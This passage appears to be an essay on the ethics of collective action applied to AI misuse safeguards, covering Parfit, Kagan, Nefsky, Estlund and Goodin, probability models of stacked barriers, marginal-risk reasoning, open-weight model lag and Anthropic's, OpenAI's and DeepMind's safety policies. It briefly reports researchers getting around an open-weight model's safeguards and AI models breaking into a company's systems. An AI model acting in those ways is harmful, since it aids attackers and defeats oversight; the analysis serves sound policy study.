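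*Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's original view, but argues that whether people act wrongly in such cases depends on their intentions. The gunmen intend to kill and the developer does not, so the developer is easier to excuse. But the excuse would be weak if the developer had read the conversation, understood the plan, and left the account open because another model would have helped anyway.

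### Small chances and large stakes

Kagan (2011), responding to Parfit's chapter, tries to answer the futility argument while accepting that only consequences matter. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens die, but a customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) gives the general result that a 1/N chance of causing N deaths is an expected loss of one life.

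The hosted developer can reason the same way. Its refusal might stop the plot because the plotters give up, because they draw attention to themselves while looking for a substitute, or because the substitute isn't good enough. Suppose the chance that refusing stops the plot is only 1 in 1,000, and the attack would kill 5,000 people. Refusing then saves five lives on average, which would justify paying for many hours of review.

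Kagan thinks a similar argument applies to the torturers. If a victim would report no pain before the first press and agony after the last, there must be some press at which his report changes. That press makes a difference, and no torturer can be sure it isn't his. Julia Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that there need not be such a press. Words such as "pain" have vague boundaries, and perhaps no single press takes the victim from comfort to pain, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap.

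This disagreement matters less for catastrophic misuse than for pollution, because an attack usually either succeeds or fails. A bigger problem for the expected-value reply is that the odds depend on what the person already knows. The butcher's customer has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting his next order only if she has no idea where the count stands. If she knows that he throws away ten unsold chickens every evening, her chance may be far lower. If six other models would certainly answer the plotters' questions, the chance that one refusal stops them is close to zero, not one in seven. The expected-value argument therefore works only if the developer has some reason to think that the alternatives might fail.

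Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, offers a different reason to act. She describes a woman who votes for Hillary Clinton and sees her vote as real progress towards victory, without imagining that it will decide the election. Nefsky thinks the voter is right that an act can help to bring about a result without making the difference, as long as the result is still open and might fail to come about partly because too few people act that way. In an example from Parfit, people each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men dying of thirst in a desert. On Nefsky's view, adding a pint helps if the cart might otherwise hold too little, even though no man would notice the loss of a single pint. Adding a pint no longer helps once the cart is full.

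In the invented case, whether a safeguard matters depends on which outcome it is meant to prevent. If the plotters already have a model that can do the whole job, further refusals cannot deprive them of one. But it is not yet settled whether next year's more capable models will be equally easy to misuse. A developer that keeps its safeguards may help prevent that, although its contribution alone will not decide the outcome.

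Fanciullo argues in *What Is the Point of Helping?* that Nefsky's account gives problematic results in certain cases, so that we may have no reason to help in any case. He adds that even if we sometimes have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the one she identifies. In practice, a company that learns it has some reason to help still doesn't know whether to hire two reviewers or two hundred, and it is hard to see how it could decide without estimating how much good they would do.

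### Barriers in a row and barriers side by side

Safeguards are sequential when a misuser must get past all of them, and substitutable when getting past any one is enough. The argument from futility applies to substitutable safeguards. The percentages below are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose an attack needs a model, then rented computers, then materials, and each stage has a barrier that stops half of attempts. If the barriers fail independently, so that an attempt which gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next, the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each:

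0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%.

If one company improves its barrier from stopping 50% of attempts to stopping 80%, and the other two barriers still stop 50% each, the share of attempts that succeed falls from 12.5% to 5% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). The company has cut successful attacks by more than half without anyone else doing anything.

Now suppose a misuser could use any of three developers' models, and their safeguards stop 80%, 80% and 20% of attempts. If he knows this, he goes to the third developer and succeeds 80% of the time. If one of the other two improves its safeguards to stop 95%, he still succeeds 80% of the time. So the manager's argument is correct, at least about this misuser.

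But some misusers never switch, perhaps because they don't know about other models or lack the skill to run one. Suppose half of all misusers are in this group and are spread evenly over the three developers. Then 20% of them get through at each of the two strong developers and 80% at the weakest, an average of 40%. The other half switch to the weakest developer, where 80% get through, so the overall figure is 60%. If one strong developer goes from blocking 80% of misusers to blocking 95%, the average among those who never switch falls to 35%, and the overall figure to 57.5%. If instead the weakest developer went from blocking 20% to blocking 50%, the overall figure would fall to 40%.

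The strong developer's 2.5-point gain might matter a lot if the harm is mass death. But it could matter less than it seems, because people who give up after one refusal are probably less able to carry out an attack than people who keep looking.

Real cases usually mix the two arrangements. In the invented case, the plotters can use the hosted model and buy materials from the supplier, or run the open-weight model on rented computers and buy the same materials. Suppose the hosted developer stops 80% of attempts, the open-weight model's refusals stop 20%, and the cloud provider and the supplier stop 50% each. The plotters choose whichever route gives them the better chance of success.

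| Improvement | Success with the hosted model | Success with the open-weight model | Success on the better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Hosted developer stops 95% | 2.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Cloud provider stops 80% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Hosted developer stops 95% and cloud provider stops 80% | 2.5% | 8% | 8% |
| Supplier stops 80% | 4% | 8% | 8% |

The hosted developer's improvement achieves nothing by itself but becomes useful once the cloud provider has improved too. So a developer can be right that a better safeguard would be futile today and wrong to drop the plan, especially if it can find out what the cloud provider intends to do. The supplier's improvement helps immediately because both routes pass through it. (If there are other suppliers with weaker checks, they are substitutes in turn, and the same problem returns.)

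The plotters also probably don't know the odds, though the table assumes they do. Trying the wrong route takes time and leaves records. The four continued after the hosted model refused to answer their questions, but they then had to deal with the cloud provider, which now has a payment card on file. The refusal therefore gave a second company a chance to stop them.

### When barriers fail together

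Barriers often fail for the same reason. If a single disguise fools all three sequential barriers, the half of attempts that get past the first also get past the other two. The last two barriers then add no protection, and 50% of attempts succeed, rather than the 12.5% that would succeed if the barriers failed independently.

Differences in skill have a similar effect. Suppose half of misusers are novices, whom each barrier stops 90% of the time, and half are experts, whom each stops only 10% of the time. On its own, each barrier still stops half of all attempts. But 0.1% of novices and 72.9% of experts get past all three, so the overall success rate is 36.5%. Multiplying the average pass rates would give 12.5%, about a third of the actual rate.

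Two barriers that each stop half of attempts will together stop every attempt if they catch different halves. A cloud provider may therefore prevent more misuse by looking for unusual payments, which no developer can see, than by running a second copy of the developer's filter.

When a misuser needs to get past only one of several developers, he gains by trying them all if their safeguards fail independently. If three developers would stop him 80%, 80% and 20% of the time, all three stop him only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% of the time, so he succeeds 87.2% of the time. Raising one of the stronger safeguards to 95% lowers his success rate to 84.8%, a small improvement that the simpler calculation misses. If the failures are correlated so that anyone who could get past a strong developer could also get past the weak one, trying all three gives him no advantage over trying the weak one alone, and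 he succeeds 80% of the time before and after the improvement. Misusers can also combine several models, so a developer cannot assume that its model's partial help is harmless.

### Marginal risk

Many people in AI policy judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what a misuser could already do with what others provide. This is sensible up to a point. A model protects nobody by withholding a fact that every chemistry library contains. Several AI companies have written marginal risk or competitors' conduct into their safety policies.

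But the baseline for this comparison shifts as each new model is released. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 5%. A developer releases a model that raises it to 6% and truthfully reports adding one percentage point. A second developer raises it from 6% to 7% and reports the same. After ten such releases the chance is 15%, although each developer added only one point. A rule that permitted any release adding less than two points would have permitted all ten, and would permit the next ten as well.

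Parfit described the same error when he warned against ignoring very small chances. In his example, there are many nuclear reactors, each with many parts that have a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically on a given day. Ignoring any one of these chances may seem reasonable, but if engineers ignore all of them, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon.

Duplicate releases cause a different problem. Suppose two developers publish equally capable models on the same day, and either model alone would have raised the risk from 5% to 15%. Because each model adds nothing when the other is available, both developers can report a marginal risk of zero, even though together they raised the risk by ten percentage points. Each of Parfit's gunmen could similarly say that the man would have died anyway.

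A regulator could avoid both results by measuring every release against a fixed baseline, such as the risk at the start of the year, and limiting the total increase. It would then have to decide how to divide the allowed increase among developers. Even without a regulator, a company can report how much risk its model adds beyond existing models, which helps people judge whether withholding it would do any good. It can also report how much risk all models together add compared with a world without them, which shows whether the industry as a whole is becoming dangerous.

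### How soon a substitute arrives

The futility argument assumes that another model would help "just as much". For the most capable models, this is usually false at first and becomes true later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured the delay for models in general. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it compared the best open-weight model with earlier leading models and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better on an index that combines many tests. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must have the higher score. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of about three months.

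*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured only hacking ability. It found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as leading closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against a company network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

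More recent figures do not show a steady trend. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a different index of hacking ability. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same model comparable to Mythos Preview in some tests. GLM-5.3 came out in August, about four months after Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's tests suggest a shorter lag than Barry's estimate. Anthropic competes with Z.ai but also has an interest in its own models appearing to be ahead, so it is hard to say which way this would bias the result.

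Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind in general ability when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, still the smallest lag of any open-weight model. The lag can depend greatly on the task. Raschka puts K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, 95 days behind at release, but in a British and American government assessment of hacking ability in July, K3 scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

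These estimates may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public ones, and that developers of closed models do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

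Anyone may download an open-weight model, but most people lack the hardware to run the largest ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by the non-profit Mozilla, which estimated that these models trail the leading ones by about 4.4 months. The files for one of them, Kimi K3, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. Most misusers would have to rent these chips, which gives a cloud provider a chance to stop them. They could avoid renting by choosing a smaller model, but it would be less capable. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

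None of these figures gives the lag that matters most to the hosted developer in the invented case. The plotters need a model that is good enough for their plan, not the best in the world. If such a model was already available last year, the hosted developer's refusal delays them by no more than the time it takes to find it and set it up. If their plan needs something only the newest closed models can do, the refusal may delay them by months.

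### What a delay is worth

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. Suppose a new closed model can find a type of software flaw that defenders need ten months to fix. Without safeguards, attackers can exploit the flaw for all ten months. If the safeguards hold until an equivalent open-weight model appears six months later, attackers have only four months. A four-month lag would leave them six months, and if defenders needed only three months to fix the flaw, attackers would have no time to exploit it under either lag. The benefit recurs with each new generation of models, because attackers stay several months behind as long as the safeguards on the best models hold.

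The hosted model's safeguards may not hold. If someone finds a reliable way past them in the first week, attackers don't have to wait for a substitute. Defenders also have to use the time to fix flaws, and everyone who runs the software has to install the fixes. According to a report of October 29, 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. The next day, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of serious flaws that led people to call the month "Black October", and the strain on defenders trying to patch them.

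Restricting models can also slow defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Giving trusted defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can help them while still limiting attackers' access, but it only helps the organisations that the developer selects.

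For an attack that kills people directly, there may be nothing to patch, but delay can still save lives by giving people time to discover the plot. If the four lose three weeks setting up their own model, someone at the hosted developer may reach their account in the review queue, and the supplier may mention the large order to the police. The delay helps much less if nobody is reading the queue.

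The argument from futility also assumes that other developers' behaviour is fixed, but they may respond to what the first one does. In August 2026 Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, and limited the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Baptista and Chen noted that Z.ai's announcement echoed the language of Anthropic's restricted release, and quoted an analyst who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying an open release. After the weights came out, Anthropic's researchers got around the safeguards with fairly simple techniques.

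## Is each actor excused when the others will not act?

Some safeguards do good even if only one company adopts them, but others work only if competitors adopt them too. If a company knows that its competitors won't, it may conclude that it has no duty to adopt them either. The philosopher David Estlund devised a medical case with this structure. In Mellor and Shea's version, from *What Are We to Do?*, a patient will die painlessly unless he has a simple operation, in which Dr Slice must cut and Dr Patch must stitch. If only one of them acts, the patient will die in agony. Each knows that the other is going to play golf instead.

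Slice ought not to cut, since nobody will stitch, and Patch ought not to stitch, since nobody will have cut. Each therefore does the right thing by staying away, and the patient dies of something the two could easily have treated. It seems obvious that they should have operated, but it is hard to say what either did wrong, because the patient would have died even if Slice had cancelled her golf and waited in the operating theatre.

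A company that compares itself with Slice has to show that acting alone would do harm, or at least require a large sacrifice for nothing. The hosted developer in the invented case can't show this about most of its safeguards. Refusing to help the four plotters may slow them down, and it doesn't make their attack worse if an open-weight model then helps them. The comparison fits better when acting alone could backfire, as it might if the developer closed the account without warning anyone, or halted work on new models while less careful competitors carried on. Anthropic used the second example when it rewrote its safety policy in 2026, so whether the surgeons have an excuse is relevant to a real company's decisions.

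### What the surgeons ought to do together

Estlund thinks that a moral requirement can apply to several agents at once even if they do not form a group agent, and his theory of justice depends on such requirements. In *The Puzzle of Plural Obligation*, Estlund (2019) adds that these requirements can hold even if none of the agents has an obligation as a result. On this view, the surgeons ought to operate, although Slice has no obligation to cut and Patch has no obligation to stitch.

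*Prime Justice* (Estlund, 2017) uses Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. He could write it but won't, so he ought to decline. Estlund calls the requirement to decline *concessive* because it takes a moral failing for granted. The reason to decline would disappear if the professor accepted and wrote the review, whereas he ought to have accepted and written it even if he declines. Estlund concludes that the requirement to accept and write is more fundamental. Many everyday rules are concessive. For example, you should lock a borrowed bicycle because there are thieves, but that doesn't make theft acceptable.

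Suppose a competitor's recklessness makes it right for a developer to weaken a safeguard. On Estlund's view, both companies still ought to have had strong safeguards. The developer should therefore restore the stronger safeguard if the competitor reforms.

The professor controls both the accepting and the writing, so we know whom to criticise, but neither surgeon controls both halves of the operation. Mellor and Shea explain how a requirement can still apply to the pair. What people ought to do depends on which options they have and how good the results would be. Together the surgeons have four combinations of actions, and the best is for Slice to cut and Patch to stitch. For Slice alone, cutting is the worst option, because Patch would still be on the golf course if she cut.

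Conversely, two people may each have a duty to act even though they ought not both to act. Amy and Brad's grandmother, who has dementia, may have visitors on Saturday but becomes upset if more than one relative comes. Each knows that the other has booked a day at a spa instead, so each ought to visit. In the invented case, each of the two states should perhaps send an undercover officer to meet the plotters if the other won't, though two officers who didn't know about each other could wreck the investigation.

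Schwenkenbecher also believes that several people can hold a duty together, but Mellor and Shea report that she denies that such a duty can differ from what each person ought to do. The surgeons' case makes her position hard to defend. Estlund's position explains why we think the surgeons should have operated, but it gives neither of them anything to do on the morning itself and leaves the patient's family with nobody in particular to complain about. It would be odd if two people could escape all criticism because both were lazy and each knew the other was.

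### Being willing if the others are

Goodin, in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012), offers a way to criticise actors who all refuse to act. Nobody escapes a duty merely by being unwilling to do it. If others refuse to play their part in something you all ought to do together, their refusal can excuse you only if you would have played your part had they been willing. So when everyone is unwilling, no one is excused by the others' unwillingness.

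Whether Slice or Patch has an excuse depends on what each would have done if the other had agreed to come. If Slice would have cancelled her golf, she has an excuse. If both would have played golf regardless, neither has one, even though two willing surgeons in the same position would also have played.

Companies often describe unwillingness as inability. Estlund imagines a man called Bill who can't bring himself to take his rubbish out. Bill still has to take it out, because he is able to and only lacks the motivation. Similarly, a developer is able to delay a profitable model even if its directors could never bring themselves to do so.

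Goodin's test leaves a gap. Suppose both surgeons are willing to do their part, but each has booked a round of golf only because they heard the other would be playing. Both have an excuse, and the patient dies even though a phone call between the surgeons would have prevented it. A willing party should therefore also have to say that it is willing and make some effort to find out whether the others are. Otherwise, every developer could remain blameless by privately intending to do better if asked. Björnsson's principle about showing readiness would also close this gap.

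In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the legal philosopher Donald Regan pointed out that two people can each do the best thing possible given what the other is doing and still get a worse result than they could by changing together. His alternative, cooperative utilitarianism, includes a step like the phone call. Each person should find out who else is willing to cooperate, work out the best plan for that group given how everyone else will behave, and then carry out her part. If both surgeons follow this advice, they find each other and operate. If only Slice follows it, she has no one to cooperate with, and her best plan is to leave the patient alone.

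Regan's theory is more practical than Estlund's because it starts with a task that anyone can begin. But it works best when people can recognise who is willing to cooperate, and companies have reasons to exaggerate their willingness. It also assumes that the cooperators all want the best outcome for everyone. Competing developers may all want to prevent an attack, but each also wants to sell more than the others.

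Felix Pinkert's *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (2015) addresses people in Slice's position by adding to consequentialism a requirement about how people would act in other circumstances. On this view, Slice is right not to cut, but she also ought to be someone who would cut if Patch were ready to stitch. This puts the fault in her dispositions rather than in anything she did that morning. It seems a fair description of two lazy surgeons, but both surgeons could have the right disposition and still play golf because each was waiting for the other. A disposition is also difficult for an outsider to check. A company's is somewhat easier to check than a surgeon's, since a company can publish what it would do and set aside staff and money to do it.

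### When does safeguarding pay?

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to adopt an expensive safeguard. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the company deciding, counting its profits and the damage a disaster would do to its business. They don't include the harm to the people an attack would kill.

| Company's choice | If the other safeguards | If the other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
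| First game: safeguard | 4 | 0 |
| First game: don't safeguard | 3 | 2 |
| Second game: safeguard | 4 | 0 |
| Second game: don't safeguard | 5 | 2 |

In the first game, a company does best if both safeguard. But it gets nothing if it is the only one to do so, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to safeguard. Call that probability p. The average results are:

Safeguard: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

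Don't safeguard: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Safeguarding and not safeguarding have equal expected payoffs when p is two-thirds, and safeguarding is better above that. A company that is 60% confident the other will safeguard expects 2.4 from safeguarding and 2.6 from not safeguarding. At 90% confidence, the figures are 3.6 and 2.9. So two companies that would both prefer a safer industry may go without safeguards because neither is confident enough that the other will adopt them.

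In the second game, a company that skips the safeguard while the other adopts it gets 5 instead of 3. Skipping it is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p on average, which is more than 4p whatever p is. Even a company that is certain the other will adopt the safeguard does better by skipping it. Both companies reason this way and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each if both had adopted it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

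A conditional commitment is a promise to act if specified others also act. Suppose the first developer announces that it will safeguard if the second does. In the first game, the second developer can believe this, because once the second has safeguarded, the first gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. The second developer can therefore expect 4 from safeguarding and 2 from refusing. The same announcement is much less believable in the second game, where the first developer would gain a point by breaking its word.

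The commitment can work in the second game only if something changes the payoffs. If a company lost 2 points for breaking its word, through a fine, say, or because customers and staff left, its payoff for doing so would fall from 5 to 3, and the second game would become the same as the first. The companies could also arrange to switch their safeguards on at the same moment, with neither able to switch its own off alone, so that neither could get 5.

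Even in the first game, conditional commitments can leave both companies waiting. If each promises to act only after the other has acted, both can keep their promises by never acting. To avoid this, they need to agree on a date to act, or one of them has to go first.

A stricter audit can also lead companies to cooperate even if their aims haven't changed. Suppose the first developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the second has a working safeguard, and then the second passes an audit. If 90% of companies with working safeguards would pass, and 30% of those without, the first developer's confidence should rise to 0.45/0.60, or 75%, which is enough to make its own safeguard worthwhile. If half the companies without working safeguards would also pass, its confidence should rise only to 0.45/0.70, or about 64%, which is not enough.

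A company that claims to be in the first game, and would adopt the safeguard if the others did, can have the excuse that Goodin describes. A company that claims to be in the second game admits that it would profit from skipping the safeguard even if every competitor adopted it. If it would skip the safeguard even then, its competitors' unwillingness doesn't excuse it. It might be willing to give up the extra profit, but then it should give people some reason to believe that.

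### Anthropic's collective-action argument

In 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained this commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how an exception to it changed across versions. At first, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

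Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic revised the text four more times by July, but kept the reasoning. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk of a catastrophe depends on what all the developers do.
2. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.
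3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.
4. The world could end up less safe than if it had not paused.
5. So a developer should not commit itself in advance to pausing whatever the others do.

Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons. It could not always tell whether a model had passed a threshold, so its case for asking others to act was weak. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

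Steps 2 to 4 put Anthropic in Slice's position, where acting alone would make matters worse. They assume that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front of the field. This may be true, but most developers can believe it about themselves, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. The argument also applies only to measures that would make a developer lose its place in the race, so it doesn't justify leaving flagged accounts unread, for example. And it supports keeping the option to continue, which is different from deciding to continue.

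Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including filters on dangerous conversations and measures against theft of the model. It recommends that every developer be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and it expects to meet that standard itself.

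The gap is wider for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. For these models, the recommendation is that even well-resourced groups should be unlikely to defeat the safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and advise policymakers on detecting them. It says it expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons, but does not say this for new ones.

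Cooperation would also make some safeguards less burdensome. Anthropic notes that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their models. In the two games, an agreement could raise both the payoff from safeguarding together and each company's confidence that the other will do so.

### Three promises about competitors

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's conduct would depend on its competitors.

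| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead with a "highly capable" model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
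| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement on Anthropic's, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The definition of "highly capable" limits the first two promises. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. A model doesn't qualify merely because it could help someone make a biological weapon. So until AI can automate research on that scale, only the third promise, which doesn't require delay, applies to the kind of misuse in the invented case.

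The second promise also requires evidence about *all* relevant competitors. If each competitor independently has a 90% chance of having strong safety measures, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three competitors and 59% with five. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from this promise, and the first promise does not apply unless Anthropic has a clear lead. Neither of the first two promises therefore covers an industry in which several companies are close together, some careful and some careless, a situation that seems quite likely.

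Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and the company says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. That is reassuring about its intentions, but a competitor deciding whether to adopt a costly safeguard can't rely on it.

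Williams and Freund identify what may be the most important change. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Now it starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Both policies are conditional, but they give opposite results when nobody knows what the others are doing. In the first game, two developers with the old rule would both keep their safeguards on and get 4 each, while two with the new rule would leave them off and get 2 each.

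If Anthropic decides that the risk from the industry as a whole is high but goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must publish what it knows about its competitors and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the report. These requirements at least make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse without checking what they are doing.

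### Criticism and defence of the new policy

Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy organisation GovAI, first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted attention from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas admitting to high risk in a published report probably won't. A pause might also have persuaded others that the danger was real. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, and some may now weaken theirs without becoming more open in return.

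They also think that Anthropic has not followed its own argument far enough. If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it does. It could also have made more commitments that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys its most capable models. These suggestions are hard to reject, because Anthropic could follow them even if its competitors were careless.

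On balance, though, they defend the change. They see three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. Arguably, Anthropic could also have kept the high starting point and published in advance exactly what evidence about competitors would justify lowering it. Competitors would then have known what they had to do to keep Anthropic's safeguards in place.

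Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the new version, gives the fullest defence of it in *responsible scaling policy v3*, though he speaks for himself in the post. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He grants that people could easily have thought Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

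Karnofsky is probably right that anyone could have read the exception. But a promise is less useful to other companies if its maker has the right to revise it. In the first game, one developer's commitment helps only if it raises the other's confidence above two-thirds, and a commitment that its maker can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep may not raise confidence that far.

His main argument is that rigid promises can make a company behave worse. Under the old policy, passing a threshold had such burdensome consequences that staff had an incentive to conclude that a model had not passed it. He believes that meeting the security requirements at the higher levels would have meant pausing, perhaps for years. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone in the present political climate, it would look alarmist and other developers would gain energy, money and recruits. He doubts that the industry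 is in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. If so, Anthropic's example will not persuade those companies to pause, and someone else will have to change their incentives.

Karnofsky also says he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative. This is very close to the willingness Goodin requires, though it is one employee's view, not a company commitment. Karnofsky regards the promises in the appendix as signals of intention rather than a solution to the coordination problem, because Anthropic can't see enough of what its competitors do. A duty to pause whenever proof was lacking could commit Anthropic to a large sacrifice that nobody thought wise. That is a good reason to be cautious about pausing, and also a reason for companies to make their own safeguards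 easier for competitors to verify, as Anthropic says it intends to do.

### Would they act if the others did?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for competitors' actions differently in their policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 starts from a fixed set of safeguards, but OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

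Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. The company recommends its measures to the whole industry and says they will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It adds that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures.

Goodin's test is whether each company would do its part if the others did theirs. OpenAI's text meets it fairly well, because the company says it will do its part until somebody else fails to. A competitor that wants OpenAI to keep its safeguards therefore knows roughly what to do. The weakness is that OpenAI's safeguards are then compared with those of whichever developer has failed. If a careless competitor stops 20% of misuse attempts, a company that used to stop 80% could drop to 30% and still be more protective than that competitor. Only OpenAI's own judgement about the overall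 risk would prevent such a drop.

Google DeepMind's text does worse on this test. In it, the company warns that it may hold back if others do, but does not promise to go ahead if they go ahead. Anthropic's second promise comes closest to stating the willingness Goodin has in mind, because the company promises to match competitors that contain the risk, delaying its own models if necessary. But the promise covers only highly capable models, and Anthropic does not say what it would do if four out of five competitors were ready.

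Suppose each of the three companies fails to adopt a costly safeguard and cites the other two's inaction. On Goodin's view, a company has an excuse only if it would have acted had the others done so. One way to find out is for each company to tell a trusted third party the minimum the others would have to do for it to act. If the conditions were compatible, the third party could say so, and any company that still held back would lose its excuse. A company that refused to name a condition would give people reason to doubt that it had ever been willing to act.

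Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more public offer in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that countries cooperate too. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call to pace the frontier and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators.

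Starting with evaluators was sensible because a company loses much less by admitting them when others don't than by pausing when others don't, and their findings can give its competitors the evidence that conditional commitments require. Evaluators would work like the stricter audit in the first game, provided that they can report to people outside the company. The agreement on pace is much less definite. A leader's praise for coordination does not by itself excuse either man's company for inaction. To turn that praise into an offer, the company would have to say who must join, what they would slow down and how anyone would check.

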